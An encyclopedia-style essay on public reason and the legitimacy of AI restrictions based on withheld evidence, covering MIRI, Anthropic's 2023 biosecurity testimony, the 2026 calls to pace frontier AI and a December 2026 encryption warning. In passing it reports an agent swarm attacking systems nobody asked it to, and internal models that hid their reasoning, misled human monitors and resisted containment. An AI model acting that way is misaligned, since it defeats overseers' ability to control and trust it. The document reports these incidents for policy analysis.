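# Public reason and AI policy based on undisclosed grounds

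## Public reason and withheld reasons

Public reason is a family of views in political philosophy on which political power needs a justification that all reasonable citizens can accept or assess. It has roots in Hobbes, Rousseau and Kant, but its modern form owes most to the American philosopher John Rawls, who developed it in *Political Liberalism* in the early 1990s and returned to it in *The Idea of Public Reason Revisited* (1997). The idea bears on AI policy because some calls to pause AI development, restrict it, or keep parts of the research secret rest partly on withheld grounds, which are evidence or arguments that their holders think too dangerous to publish. Citizens subject to such a policy can examine only the open case for it, meaning everything its supporters have published. Can such a policy be legitimate, and how much would its supporters have to disclose?

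A policy is legitimate in this sense if it is morally permissible to impose it by force of law, whether or not it is popular. Stone and Mittelstadt (2024), in *Legitimate Power, Illegitimate Automation*, complain that writers on technology often confuse legitimacy with popularity. These writers follow a habit in social science, going back to readings of Max Weber, of counting an institution as legitimate if the public believes that it is. The public can be wrong, as it was about Volkswagen, Wells Fargo and Enron, which all passed for upstanding companies until their misconduct came out. All three had concealed that misconduct, which is a good reason not to treat public approval as proof of legitimacy where some of the relevant facts are hidden.

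### The public justification principle

Most theorists of public reason hold some version of the public justification principle. As Donahue (2023) puts it in *The Dark Knowledge Problem*, a law is legitimate only if all reasonable citizens have sufficient reason of the right kind to accept it. A law is publicly justified when they do. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Public Justification* gives a more formal version, in which a coercive law *L* is justified for a public *P* exactly when every member *i* has sufficient grounds, *Rᵢ*, for endorsing *L*.

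In this principle, a reason is sufficient for someone when some considerations favour it and none defeat it. The word "reasonable" prevents the principle from giving everyone a veto, since a law against murder does not need the assent of people who want to commit one. Rawls's reasonable persons are ready to propose fair terms of cooperation and to keep to them if others will, and they accept that people who reason honestly will still disagree. The reason must also be of the right kind. Donahue gives the example of a law that rests on theism. If theism is true, atheists may have some sort of reason to accept the law, but it does not count because they cannot recognise it as a reason in their own best judgement.

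The principle therefore requires more than a correct argument for the law, but less than citizens' actual consent.

If people disagreed about policy only because some of them were stupid, prejudiced or selfish, correctness would be enough, and those who had the right answer could impose it and tell the rest that the fault was theirs. Rawls thought that much disagreement has other sources, which he called the burdens of judgment. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Public Reason*, the evidence on a hard question is often complex and conflicting, people can reasonably differ over how much weight each consideration deserves, concepts are vague and run into hard cases, and a person's whole life experience affects how she reads the evidence. Free people who reason well under these conditions will go on disagreeing about religion, morality and the good life, and further argument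 cannot be relied on to bring them to agreement.

Once we admit disagreement of this kind, we treat our own judgment as having authority over other people's if we impose a law on grounds they cannot reach. The philosopher Charles Larmore argues that securing conformity by threat of force alone fails to respect people, because it uses them as objects of coercion and ignores their capacity to think about what they are told to do. Other defenders of public reason appeal to political autonomy, the interest that citizens have in understanding and endorsing the constraints they live under. Some appeal instead to the civic friendship of people who uphold just institutions together, or to the practical point that institutions last longer when people can see that they are just. Critics such as Joseph Raz doubt that these considerations are strong enough to justify the principle. It has a real drawback,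 since it tells citizens to set aside some sound arguments.

If citizens may not rely on whatever they take to be true, they need a common stock to draw on. For Rawls this consists of political values from the public culture of a constitutional democracy, such as equal basic liberties and equality of opportunity, and guidelines for inquiry, which govern how citizens handle evidence. Rawls would have citizens rely on "plain truths now widely accepted, or available, to citizens generally", including common sense and the uncontroversial conclusions of science. He excludes religious and philosophical doctrines, and also elaborate economic theories that experts dispute. Gaus, the principal rival within the tradition, does not require citizens to share reasons. On his view, a law can be justified when each citizen has a sufficient reason of her own, even one drawn from a religion that her neighbours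 reject.

Rawls set the limits of public reason with controversial claims in mind, but his wording suggests that they also exclude a finding that a laboratory keeps in its own files, however solid, because it is hardly a plain truth available to citizens generally. This reading assumes that the requirement covers claims of fact as well as values, which is disputed. Donahue thinks that a law resting on empirical claims that a citizen has no sufficient reason to accept can show her as much disrespect as one resting on somebody else's religion.

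The advocate of secrecy can reply that the principle concerns the reasons citizens have, and a person can have a reason that nobody has presented to her. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on public justification states explicitly that public justification is not a process of exchanging reasons. So a failure to explain a law does not by itself show that the law lacks a justification, and the openly stated reasons may be enough on their own. But Donahue points out that in the vast majority of cases, citizens come to have sufficient reason to accept a law only because somebody tells them something, through news reports, social media or government websites. What speakers choose to leave out will therefore usually affect what citizens have reason to accept.

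### Hypothetical and actual publicity

Publicity is a related but older requirement that a policy and its grounds be openly stated, or at least be able to survive open statement. The standard source is Kant's 1795 essay *Perpetual Peace*, which declares that an action affecting the rights of others is wrong if its "maxim is incompatible with publicity" (a maxim is the general principle on which someone acts). In Kant's clearest example, a small state divides the territory of a larger one, and the larger state adopts the principle that it may annex small neighbours whenever its own preservation requires it. The larger state could not announce this principle without undermining its plan, because the small states would unite against it or other powers would contest the annexation. Kant took this need for concealment as a sign that the principle was unjust.

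Kant's publicity test can show that a maxim is wrong but not that it is right, since a maxim that passes may be wrong for other reasons. The test applies to the maxim, not to each action or fact that falls under it, which leaves room for some secrecy in practice. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Publicity* (2005) explains that Kant had an ideal, rational public in mind, so the test is a thought experiment and nobody has to publish anything to run it.

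Kant did not say how specific a maxim should be, and the result of his publicity test can depend on this. If the police announce that they will move against the local mafia on a given day, the suspects will hide and the raid will fail. A maxim that includes the date therefore fails the test, yet few people would call the raid unjust. The more general maxim that police may conceal the timing of lawful raids can be published without harm. The legal philosopher David Luban concluded that the more specific the maxim, the more likely publication is to defeat it. Readers can therefore make harmless secrets fail the test by stating the maxim narrowly, or make almost any secret pass by stating it broadly.

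In Kant's example of the large state, the plan fails because its victims and rivals can resist. Another awkward consequence is that a state too strong for anyone to resist could publish the same maxim without endangering its plan, and so pass the test. Luban suggested that when publicity would frustrate a plan, this counts against the plan only if those who would frustrate it have, at least in part, morally good grounds for doing so. On that reading, the small states' resistance is good evidence against the annexation, but the mafia's flight is no evidence about whether the raid is just.

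Hypothetical publicity requires only that the reason for a policy could be stated, while actual publicity requires that somebody state it. Actual publicity comes in degrees, since citizens may each know the reason, may also know that the others know it, or may be in a position to debate it. Luban thought that hypothetical publicity depends in practice on actual publicity, because officials are more likely to frame policies that could withstand exposure if they expect to be exposed. Mill made much the same point about power in general, arguing that merely having to account for one's conduct is a strong incentive to act in ways one can decently defend.

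Actual publicity can do harm even when it reveals no dangerous facts. James Madison believed that the delegates who wrote the American constitution in 1787 could change their minds only because they met in secret, since they would have felt bound to defend any position they had taken in public. Ellen Meade and David Stasavage found that when central banks publish the minutes of their meetings, expert members who are concerned about their careers become less willing to dissent. These are arguments for deliberating in private. They do not obviously support withholding the grounds for a decision afterwards, as an advocate with an undisclosed ground proposes to do.

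### Information hazards and other grounds for silence

The usual defence of such withholding appeals to the idea of an information hazard. The term comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose *Information Hazards* (2011) defines it as a risk that arises from spreading, or possibly spreading, true information that may cause harm or enable someone to cause it. The idea is an ordinary one. A burglar who knows where you keep your money and when you will be home can rob you more easily. Bostrom's father used to avoid the news before watching recorded football matches, but Bostrom's grandfather, who had watched them live, would drop hints about the score.

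Bostrom also classifies hazards by what spreads. The genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen is a data hazard. The idea of making a bomb from nuclear fission is an idea hazard, because a suitably prepared reader can work out the details, and sometimes learning that something is possible is enough. An attention hazard arises when someone highlights facts that are already in print. An enemy looking for ways to do damage has too many options to explore, and public discussion of our worst vulnerabilities narrows the search.

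These distinctions limit what redaction can achieve in policy argument. An advocate can often cut a dangerous recipe out of the evidence and publish the rest, but if the reason for alarm is itself a dangerous idea, there may be no informative summary that is safe to publish. Bostrom also warns that clumsy suppression often backfires, since an adversary who notices the effort may conclude that the secret is worth having. He cites *Spycatcher*, a rather dull memoir that became a bestseller in the 1980s after the British government tried to ban it.

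Bostrom's definition of an information hazard covers only true information. If an advocate sincerely withholds an argument as hazardous but the argument is mistaken, there was no information hazard in his sense, and outsiders who cannot read the argument are badly placed to discover the mistake. Bostrom also does not treat the label as a licence for secrecy. He declines to estimate how common or serious such hazards are, says that the best response in many cases is to do nothing, and observes that policies restricting information have often served special interests.

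Bostrom's category is wider than the one needed here. It includes, for example, threats to a firm's trade secrets, which raise a different issue. A person may withhold the grounds for a policy for any of four reasons. The grounds may be hazardous. They may be commercially confidential, so that publishing them would harm the firm by helping a competitor. The holder may be bound to silence by a contract or a classification rule, and might gladly speak if it were lifted. Or the holder may be unable to put the grounds into words, as when an experienced engineer distrusts a design but cannot say why. The rest of this section concerns only hazard, because it is the only one of the four in which the reason for silence is that disclosure would harm the public. In practice the reasons overlap. A result about how to make an AI system more capable could be both dangerous and commercially valuable, so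 a company that withholds it on safety grounds also protects its lead, and outsiders cannot tell the two motives apart.

### Deep and shallow secrets

Secrets also differ in whether outsiders know that something is being withheld. The sociologist Kim Lane Scheppele drew this distinction in 1988 for disputes between private parties, and the political scientists Amy Gutmann and Dennis Thompson applied it to government in 1996. The legal scholar David Pozen has given it the fullest treatment. His *Deep Secrecy* (2010) explains Scheppele's definition with the example of an employee who has learned that her boss held a closed meeting about her performance, but not what was said there. What happened at the meeting is a shallow secret, because she knows that the secret exists but not its content. If she had no idea that there was a meeting, it would be a deep secret.

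Someone who knows that she is missing something can ask for it, try to guess it, protest, or refuse to cooperate until she gets an answer, but the target of a deep secret can do none of these things. Scheppele concluded that deep secrets are presumptively unjust and that the law should forbid them unless there are compelling reasons to allow them. The presumption has exceptions, and Pozen mentions the surprise birthday party, a deep secret kept for its target's benefit.

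For state secrets, Pozen replaces the simple division between shallow and deep with a continuum. A secret becomes shallower as more people know that it exists, as those people become more varied in their roles and loyalties, as they know more about it, and as they learn of it sooner. Timing matters because people can't influence a decision if they learn of it only after the policy has taken effect. A secret's depth also depends a good deal on how one describes it. During the Second World War, every American could assume that the government was developing new weapons, but hardly anyone outside the programme could have anticipated an atomic bomb. The programme was therefore a shallow secret when described as weapons development and a deep one when described as the development of an atomic bomb.

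The distinction applies fairly easily to advocates. A campaigner who presents the public case for a pause as the whole case, while privately relying on something more, keeps a deep secret. If the campaigner admits to having further evidence but declines to share it, the secret becomes shallow, though not very shallow. Pozen expects citizens to have some ability to estimate what is being kept from them, and "there are things I cannot tell you" gives them little basis for an estimate. A fuller hint would help, but it may be an information hazard, since people with bad intentions could also learn from it that there is something to find.

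The public justification principle requires that people who must obey a law have reasons for it that they can recognise by their own standards. If those reasons are dangerous to disclose, publishing them may help cause the harm the law is meant to prevent. An advocate of such a law must ask citizens to accept it on grounds they cannot examine, publish the reasons despite the risk, or rely only on reasons that can be safely disclosed.

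## AI policy calls with undisclosed grounds

AI organisations were withholding research on safety grounds years before any of that research came up in testimony to a legislature. In November 2018, Nate Soares, then executive director of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), announced that its research would be "nondisclosed-by-default". MIRI is a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that studies how to keep AI smarter than people from causing a catastrophe. Under the policy, results would stay inside the institute unless somebody explicitly decided to release them, usually because they expected a particular safety benefit.

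Soares was partly concerned about information hazards. MIRI hoped to become less confused about how intelligent systems work, and such insights could also help other people build more powerful AI without making it safe. But Soares also thought that researchers would think better without stopping at each new idea to ask whether it was safe to share or how to explain it to strangers. This second reason is one of convenience and would justify silence even about harmless results.

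At the time, MIRI was asking donors to pay for research that most of them would never see, not asking for a law. In late 2020 it told them that the programme had largely failed, which outsiders who had doubted it could not have shown themselves. The institute later turned to advocacy, and since 2024 it has campaigned for an international halt to the development of the most advanced AI. Soares and MIRI's co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky set out the case for the halt publicly in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), arguing that nobody knows how to give a superhuman AI the goals its makers intend. MIRI's unpublished work may have affected how confident they are, but their argument does not depend on it, so readers can accept or reject the argument without seeing that work.

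### Biological weapons and the 2023 testimony

Anthropic, which develops the AI model Claude, relied much more directly on findings it had not published. In 2023 it worked with Gryphon Scientific, a biosecurity consultancy, on red-teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a system behave harmfully. Biosecurity experts spent more than 150 hours trying to extract dangerous biological information from Anthropic's models. In a short public account that July, the company concluded that a model without safeguards could help someone misuse biology more than internet access alone would. It judged the effect small at the time but thought it might become serious within two or three years.

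Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, presented the finding to a US Senate subcommittee the same month. He testified that making a biological weapon requires some steps that nobody can learn from Google or textbooks, and that existing models could already fill in a few of them, though incompletely and unreliably. Extrapolating from this, he saw a substantial risk that models would be able to fill in all the missing steps in two to three years. He asked for tighter security around advanced chips and AI models, a regime for testing and auditing powerful new models, and funding for research on testing. He said Anthropic had briefed officials privately and that they had found the results disquieting.

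The public did not learn which steps the models had supplied, how the experts had judged the answers, or whether anybody had tried to get the same information without a model. Publishing the steps would be dangerous because an attacker could use them. But much of the argument depended on what was withheld. The dispute was about whether a language model adds anything to a search engine and a library, since nobody doubted that biological weapons are dangerous. Anthropic offered its conclusion on the disputed question without the evidence. The forecast was a little easier to assess, because readers can doubt a straight-line extrapolation without seeing the data, though they cannot easily tell how much to doubt it.

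Other writers soon cited these statements in support of limits on open models, whose weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) anyone may download and modify. The Centre for the Governance of AI, a British research organisation, argued in *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (2023) that some future models could be too dangerous to release this way. A pseudonymous critic, 1a3orn, then checked the paper's citations on biological risk against two tests. A study should show that a model gives people information they could not easily find elsewhere, and that the lack of this information is what stops them from making a weapon. If the real obstacles are materials and laboratory skill, better information does not bring an attacker much closer to success.

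1a3orn found very little evidence that met these standards. Some of the cited papers were about using GPT-4 to plan chemistry experiments. In one of them, human experts had built 17 specialised tools for the model, so it was hard to say what the model itself had added. In another cited document, OpenAI reported that GPT-4 had re-engineered biochemical compounds that were already available online, which suggests, if anything, that the internet was enough. In the most widely cited experiment, *Can large language models democratize access to dual-use biotechnology?*, students without scientific training asked chatbots how to cause a pandemic. The chatbots named four candidate pathogens and outlined how a person might obtain one, but no comparison group tried to do the same with a search engine. 1a3orn found that a later experiment also lacked this comparison. Its participants used a model without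 its safeguards and got some, but not all, of the steps for making a dangerous virus. The experimenters had themselves found every step in published sources.

This left Anthropic's statements as the best evidence in the paper, and they rested on data that nobody outside Anthropic could examine. The paper's footnotes cited both the company's own account and a press report of Amodei's testimony, which made one undisclosed study look like two sources. 1a3orn counted the study as more than zero evidence, but not enough to base policy on. Anthropic could have answered several of 1a3orn's questions safely, without naming any pathogens. It could have said whether the experts had spent as long searching the internet, what it meant by a small effect, and how confident it was.

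Some replies corrected the audit. The paper on open models had not called for a ban on existing ones, and its authors expressly declined to claim that these were already too risky. The paper on the later experiment had proposed strict liability and compulsory insurance for catastrophes, which are much milder measures than a ban. An employee of SecureBio, the biosecurity nonprofit behind that experiment, argued that people in the field often have evidence they consider too dangerous to share, and that nobody can make sense of their views without allowing for this. The employee admitted that a researcher who has misread such evidence is still wrong.

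1a3orn agreed but said that an organisation that wants laws passed on the basis of secret information is making an extraordinary claim in a democratic society. 1a3orn argued that such an organisation should make its published reasoning very easy to follow, say what would count against it, and pay trusted critics to help test its claims.

Published comparisons came later. In January 2024 the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, reported that teams planning a biological attack produced plans no more viable with a language model than with the internet alone. This is consistent with Anthropic's judgement that the effect was small in 2023, but it doesn't support the claim that there was any effect. In September 2025 Anthropic published a longer explanation of why it took the risk seriously. By then it had run its own trials with an internet-only group. In one, participants who used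 Claude Opus 4 scored about two and a half times as high on a planning task as that group. The trial does not meet 1a3orn's test about what really stops an attacker, because a good written plan is still a long way from a working weapon. But Anthropic was able to report the design and the scores without publishing the plans, which suggests that it could have disclosed rather more in 2023.

### The calls to limit frontier AI in late 2026

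By 2026 AI companies were asking for much broader limits, and on their own products. In the middle of the year, Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* compared political institutions faced with AI to Treebeard, the tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a day to say hello. In September, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) called for the industry to slow down and gave two reasons. The first was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because AI systems were increasingly helping to build their successors, a process called recursive self-improvement. The second was a published incident in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack.

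Much of this argument is public. METR, an outside evaluator, has published an investigation of the incident, and both Anthropic and OpenAI have described how AI is speeding up their research. Readers have less evidence about how far and how fast this is going. *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Anthropic has announced that it meets its own threshold for AI dramatically accelerating its work. Only Anthropic's staff can watch that work from day to day, and the risk report Amodei refers readers to is redacted. His most alarming claim is that in six to twelve months a more capable swarm, no better behaved, could take over the internet with a persistent botnet (a network of hijacked machines). Amodei presents this as a personal worry, and an outsider cannot tell how far it reflects what he has seen inside the company.

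He also explains why he now favours a slowdown that he thought pointless in 2023. The models of that time could not deceive or act coherently in the world, so researchers could learn little from them about controlling systems that could, but researchers have plenty to study in today's models. A citizen can weigh this argument without any access to Anthropic.

Company staff were expressing fears that depend far more on undisclosed evidence. Mills (2026) spoke to more than two dozen people familiar with debates inside Anthropic and OpenAI for *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, published by the news site Axios on November 24. They said many employees no longer believed the companies could safely release their strongest internal models. They said these models had been difficult or even impossible to contain or control in internal tests, and that the most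 advanced had hidden their reasoning or given human monitors a false account of it. Some insiders thought the companies should stop training new models entirely. An Anthropic spokesperson responded that the hardest safety work was still ahead and that the company might slow down or hold back even to its own disadvantage. OpenAI said it had adopted safety requirements that could delay releases.

The public has some indirect evidence about these models, because the companies have announced a few of the things the models did, including a proof of the Riemann hypothesis. But it has not seen the tests that frightened the staff. Mills does not report why the sources withheld the results. Confidentiality agreements and fear for their jobs seem more likely reasons than an information hazard, since an attacker would learn little from hearing that a model had concealed its reasoning. A contract or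 rule that let employees speak to a regulator would therefore remove much of the difficulty, which it could not do if the results themselves were dangerous.

Six days after that report, on November 30, the leading developers called for limits within hours of one another. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) proposed a federal law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators who work inside the companies with the same access as employees, a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, and measures to pace the frontier. VandeHei and Allen (2026) report in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* that developers would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to develop the next one, and that Amodei also suggested giving the government authority to block training or releases. Sam Altman and Greg Brockman signed OpenAI's *People must remain in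 control of the future*, which calls for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind endorsed a proposal by the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, for a global pact requiring that humans always control AI.

None of this was binding when the companies said it. The White House accord they signed in September was voluntary, and VandeHei and Allen counted no new laws in the eleven weeks after Amodei's first essay. Anthropic imposed some measures on itself. It delayed its next generation's pretraining, the longest and most expensive stage of building a model, from November to January, and paused general release of new frontier models until it had better tools for detecting misuse. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model in research aimed at improving later ones. Constantin also reports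 that more than 100 technical staff are moving to safety and security work.

The proposals do not all need the same support. An evaluator inside a company, or a compulsory audit, is a way to find out what the company knows. A citizen can have good reason to want one without knowing what the evaluator or auditor will find, and not knowing is, if anything, a reason to want it. A compulsory wait of 60 to 90 days is different because it stops a firm from doing something. The choice of that period over two weeks or a year depends on how quickly models are now improving one another, and the companies hold most of the evidence on that.

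OpenAI's position needs less evidence of this kind. Altman and Brockman argue that an AI vastly beyond our understanding might be beyond our control even if it were perfectly aligned, meaning that it had the goals its makers intended. This is a general argument about intelligence and control, and reading OpenAI's test logs would not settle whether it is right. Altman and Brockman would also require developers to demonstrate adequate safeguards before passing successive thresholds of capability. Stephen Downes (2026), in a commentary with the same title as the memo, thought this was a fancy way of saying there are no limits.

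Critics have mostly attacked the publicly stated arguments or the people making them. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) accepts that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous, but objects to letting the industry police itself and observes that Amodei, who is asking for a slower race, runs the company that is winning it. David Sacks, who co-chairs the US president's science and technology council, calls the proposed law regulatory capture. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the AI commentator Mowshowitz (2026) supports Amodei's opposition to a federal law that would override most state rules, but complains that Amodei asserts, without arguing for it, that things will turn out well if everyone does their job.

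Mowshowitz's complaint also matters for withheld evidence, because that evidence may not support the policy its holder wants. Amodei thinks stopping AI development is neither feasible nor desirable. Some of the people who spoke to Mills have drawn the opposite conclusion, apparently from the same internal models. If they are right, the disclosed evidence would support a stricter law than the one Amodei proposes, and citizens who want to halt development have as much reason to ask for it as those who oppose any limit.

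Anthropic's delay raises a smaller problem of the same sort. Amodei wrote that no safety or security incident had caused it, and that the company wanted time to protect its next model's weights and improve the model's alignment. VandeHei and Allen treat the delay as partial confirmation of the staff's fears. In the discussion below StanislavKrym (2026), *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, one reader asked how anyone could know the delay was real, since the company might simply have finished one round of pretraining and moved its computers to the next stage of work. Another answered that a sham would probably bring out a whistleblower. That is a reasonable expectation about whether the company could get away with lying, but it does not help an outsider judge whether six weeks is enough.

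### The December 2026 encryption warning

On December 2, 2026, two days after the companies' calls, the US National Security Agency (NSA), the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and the Office of the National Cyber Director warned that AI companies had told them of discoveries affecting "some cryptographic systems currently in use". They withheld almost all of the warning's technical basis but said there was no immediate and widespread threat. Much of the encryption that protects the internet relies on mathematical problems that are easy to set but extremely hard to solve. Quantum computers may eventually solve some of them, so NIST, the federal standards agency, has published post-quantum standards that use different mathematics.

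The NSA also published its own notice and guidance. According to Matishak and Martin (2026), in *Feds*, it urged owners, operators and suppliers of the government's most sensitive classified and military networks to "immediately accelerate" their move to post-quantum encryption. It told them to find and remove several encryption methods, including some common on websites and in cryptocurrencies. It did not say that anyone had broken or weakened these methods, and since the government had never approved them for such networks, little can be inferred from their appearance on the list. The NSA suggested that larger versions of established methods might suffice temporarily for systems that cannot yet switch.

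The agencies' two descriptions of the danger were hard to fit together. The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always Existed* (2026) reports that the NSA, in its own notice, called the discoveries a significant threat to systems that protect sensitive information, and that Reuters could not immediately reconcile this with the joint statement. The descriptions could both be true if the flaws are serious but hardly anyone can exploit them yet. Sabin (2026), in *NSA calls for immediate encryption upgrade after private warnings*, noted that the NSA had not identified the companies or the algorithms. The NSA also had not said whether the disclosures went beyond what was already public, and Matishak and Martin could not tell whether the agency was referring to a theoretical attack on post-quantum mathematics that Anthropic had published on November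 30 after showing it to outside cryptographers.

In a joint statement with OpenAI on December 5, Anthropic (2026) confirmed that researchers at the two companies had separately found weaknesses while testing unreleased models, and that these were unrelated to the published attack. The weaknesses lie in the underlying mathematics and have always existed, but they do not affect NIST's post-quantum standards and pose no immediate threat to the public. The companies did not say which systems are affected or whether both had found the same weaknesses. They have restricted access to the findings and are not publishing their methods or the exact dates of discovery.

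Before December 2 the discoveries were a deep secret, meaning the public did not know they existed. The warning made them a shallow secret. Three days later people also knew who held it, roughly what kind of flaw it concerned, and which standards were safe, which was enough for a network manager to act on. The information came out in stages because the companies and the government consulted closely on what to disclose and when. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) describes the joint statement as part of an effort to calm fears after a week of conflicting warnings had rattled markets.

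The companies did not explain why they are withholding the methods, but the likely reason is that an attacker could use them to read traffic or forge signatures that other people still rely on. Even naming the algorithm might help attackers, because capable mathematicians would then know where to look. Bostrom calls this an attention hazard. The companies also cite the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's view that slowing legitimate research will not stop adversaries from making similar discoveries. If she is right, secrecy only delays attackers, and it is justified for about as long as defenders need to replace the vulnerable systems. The companies gave no date for publishing the methods once those systems are replaced.

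The argument relied only partly on the withheld discoveries, because there was already a strong public case for replacing current encryption. Adversaries are collecting encrypted data now, hoping to decrypt it later. NIST has been releasing the replacement standards since 2024, and in March 2026 Google moved its recommended deadline up to 2029, a year before the date most others were working to. The secret discoveries made an existing policy more urgent. Anthropic and OpenAI have also acted on their own warning, at some expense, by moving their migration up from several years away to the first half of 2027. They would be unlikely to do this if they did not believe the warning, but it does not show outsiders how serious the flaws are.

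The only binding measure that Matishak and Martin describe is an executive order that predates the warning. President Trump signed it in June 2026, and it gives federal agencies until 2035 to finish the change, with earlier deadlines of 2030 and 2031 for the most important systems. The December notices only make recommendations. Contractors who want to keep supplying classified networks may not feel free to ignore them, but a bank or software company that doesn't do such work can. The public justification principle applies to coercive law, so a recommendation needs much less justification than a statute requiring every business to replace its encryption by 2027. A government could openly cite the quantum threat to defend such a statute, but it would have trouble explaining the date without disclosing the secret information.

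Withholding information can harm people even without coercion. Bitcoin depends on signatures based on elliptic-curve mathematics, and the companies have not said whether that mathematics is affected. Bitcoin's price rose from about $43,300 to nearly $44,700 after the joint statement, then fell back by mid-afternoon as traders tried to work out what a handful of people already knew. The Rupture Brief objects that knowledge of where the internet's cryptography fails is becoming the private property of two AI companies and the officials they consult. The companies' researchers knew before those officials did and, unlike them, do not answer to an elected government.

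## The view that restrictions need disclosed grounds

A person who has to obey a law because of evidence she may not see has an obvious complaint. Public reason gives the complaint a fairly exact form:

1. It is legitimate to impose a restriction by force of law only if every reasonable citizen has sufficient reason to accept it, and can assess that reason.
2. Citizens cannot assess a withheld ground.
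3. Some restrictions on AI depend on a withheld ground, because the open case for them does not give every reasonable citizen sufficient reason to accept them.
4. It is therefore not legitimate to impose those restrictions.

Theorists of public reason have written far more about religion and morality than about dangerous research, so the argument is an inference from their principles, and some of these theorists would reject it.

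A law depends on a withheld ground for a citizen if her existing beliefs and the open case for the law do not together give her sufficient reason to accept it, but adding the withheld ground would. The principle covers every reasonable citizen, so one such person in this position is enough to defeat the law, even if the open case satisfies everyone else. The argument has no force where the open case satisfies every reasonable citizen. It probably does not apply to a rule that lets auditors into AI companies, but it is a strong objection to a law whose date or severity nobody can defend without citing the withheld ground.

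### Quong's requirement

In a 2011 passage that Donahue quotes, the philosopher Jonathan Quong explains why one missing premise matters. If the only valid justification for a proposition Q rests on premises A, B and C, then Peter is justified in believing Q only if he is justified in believing all three. But A might be an eyewitness account that Peter has no good reason to accept. In that case nobody has justified Q to Peter, even if the account is true.

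Suppose someone argues from Anthropic's 2023 testimony that the law should forbid companies from releasing the weights of certain models. Three of the argument's premises are that models can already supply steps towards a biological weapon that people cannot find elsewhere, that the remaining gaps will soon close, and that a ban would keep the information from attackers. Peter can think about the last two for himself. The first is an eyewitness account, and Peter is worse placed than in Quong's example. He hears only that the witnesses were alarmed, not what they saw, so he cannot check their account for inconsistencies.

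Even so, the problem in Quong's example is Peter's lack of a good reason to accept the account, not secrecy. If he knew the witness and had always found her reliable, he might be justified in believing her about an event he never saw. Quong's requirement therefore rules out withheld grounds only when combined with a further view about how far listeners may rely on a speaker's word.

Many theorists hold a strict view. Thomas Nagel thought it must be possible to present the basis of your beliefs to others so that "they have what you have" and can judge for themselves. Charles Larmore requires that people could be moved to obey a rule "by the very reasons we ourselves have for imposing" it. Taken literally, Larmore's condition is stricter than the numbered argument. If a secret test result persuaded an advocate, she would fail his condition even if her public arguments convinced everyone, because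 those arguments are not what persuaded her.

This strictness is partly a response to speakers who win support for a law by leaving out a key reason that they know their listeners would reject. Someone who withholds evidence of a hazard differs from them, at least in principle, because she may be sure that the evidence would convince everyone who saw it, but her listeners cannot tell which kind of speaker she is.

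### Unexplained forecasts of catastrophe

Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) come close to this objection in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*. They observe that someone who gives odds on a horse race does not have to explain them, because people can take the odds or leave them. But a policymaker who acts on a forecast, they argue, must be able to explain it to the public, which is possible only if the forecaster has supplied an explanation. They hold that a government must justify its use of power to be legitimate, and that a liberal state should not limit freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. They think explanation matters most where a policy is burdensome and the burdens fall unevenly, as they would if governments restricted open models. For lower-stakes measures, such as preparing for economic disruption, they would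 accept forecasts that do not satisfy every reasonable person.

They then argue that nobody can explain an estimate of the chance that AI will cause human extinction. Insurers estimate the risk of car accidents from past accidents, but no past cases resemble extinction by AI. Astronomers can calculate the risk from asteroids because an impact is a purely physical event, which extinction by AI would not be. Estimates therefore rest on personal judgement, which varies widely. In a 2022 forecasting tournament, after participants had spent months trying to persuade one another, the median AI expert put the risk of extinction from AI by 2100 at 3%, and the median specialist forecaster put it at 0.38%. An AI expert at the 75th percentile gave 12%, at least a hundred times the figure from a specialist forecaster at the 25th.

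Narayanan and Kapoor argue that people can't rely on a forecaster's record instead of her reasons when the events are rare. Suppose two forecasters know the true probability of every event they forecast, and the probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1. One always reports the true probability. The other does the same unless it is below 1%, in which case she reports 1%, so she reports a one-in-a-million risk as one in a hundred. They disagree about only 1% of events. If *ε* is her floor of 0.01, the gap between their average scores is of order *ε²* under the logarithmic scoring rule and *ε³* under the Brier score, which uses squared errors. Chance variation in an average over *N* forecasts shrinks as √(0.1/*N*). Telling the two apart therefore takes on the order of 1/*ε⁴* forecasts under the logarithmic rule, or about a hundred million, and 1/*ε⁶* under the Brier score, or about a trillion.

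This argument also applies well to withheld evidence. An organisation that cannot show its evidence for a rare catastrophe will be tempted to cite its good judgement on other matters, but that record would not reveal a habit of exaggerating rare dangers.

Much of the rest of Narayanan and Kapoor's argument does not carry over to secret evidence, because they were criticizing forecasters who they thought had no evidence to show. A laboratory that has measured what its model can do has evidence, even if it refuses to publish it. Anyone who extends their view to hazardous secrets can therefore keep the premise about legitimacy, but not the argument that the estimates are unreliable. It is also not quite clear whom the explanation is for. They say policymakers must be able to explain forecasts to the public, but they want forecasters to show their methods so that policymakers can decide whether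 the justification is good enough. A closed briefing could let policymakers decide that and still leave them unable to explain the forecasts to the public.

Since then the two have turned from probabilities to policies. In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), they urged governments to make reducing uncertainty a policy goal in its own right and to rely on resilience, the capacity to withstand and recover from harm. *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2026) sets out three features that they think make a policy need an unusually strong justification: restricting an activity because of harm that is only anticipated, burdening people who are not directly responsible for the harm, and bypassing the normal process of government by means such as emergency declarations. The more of these features a policy has,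 the stronger the justification it needs.

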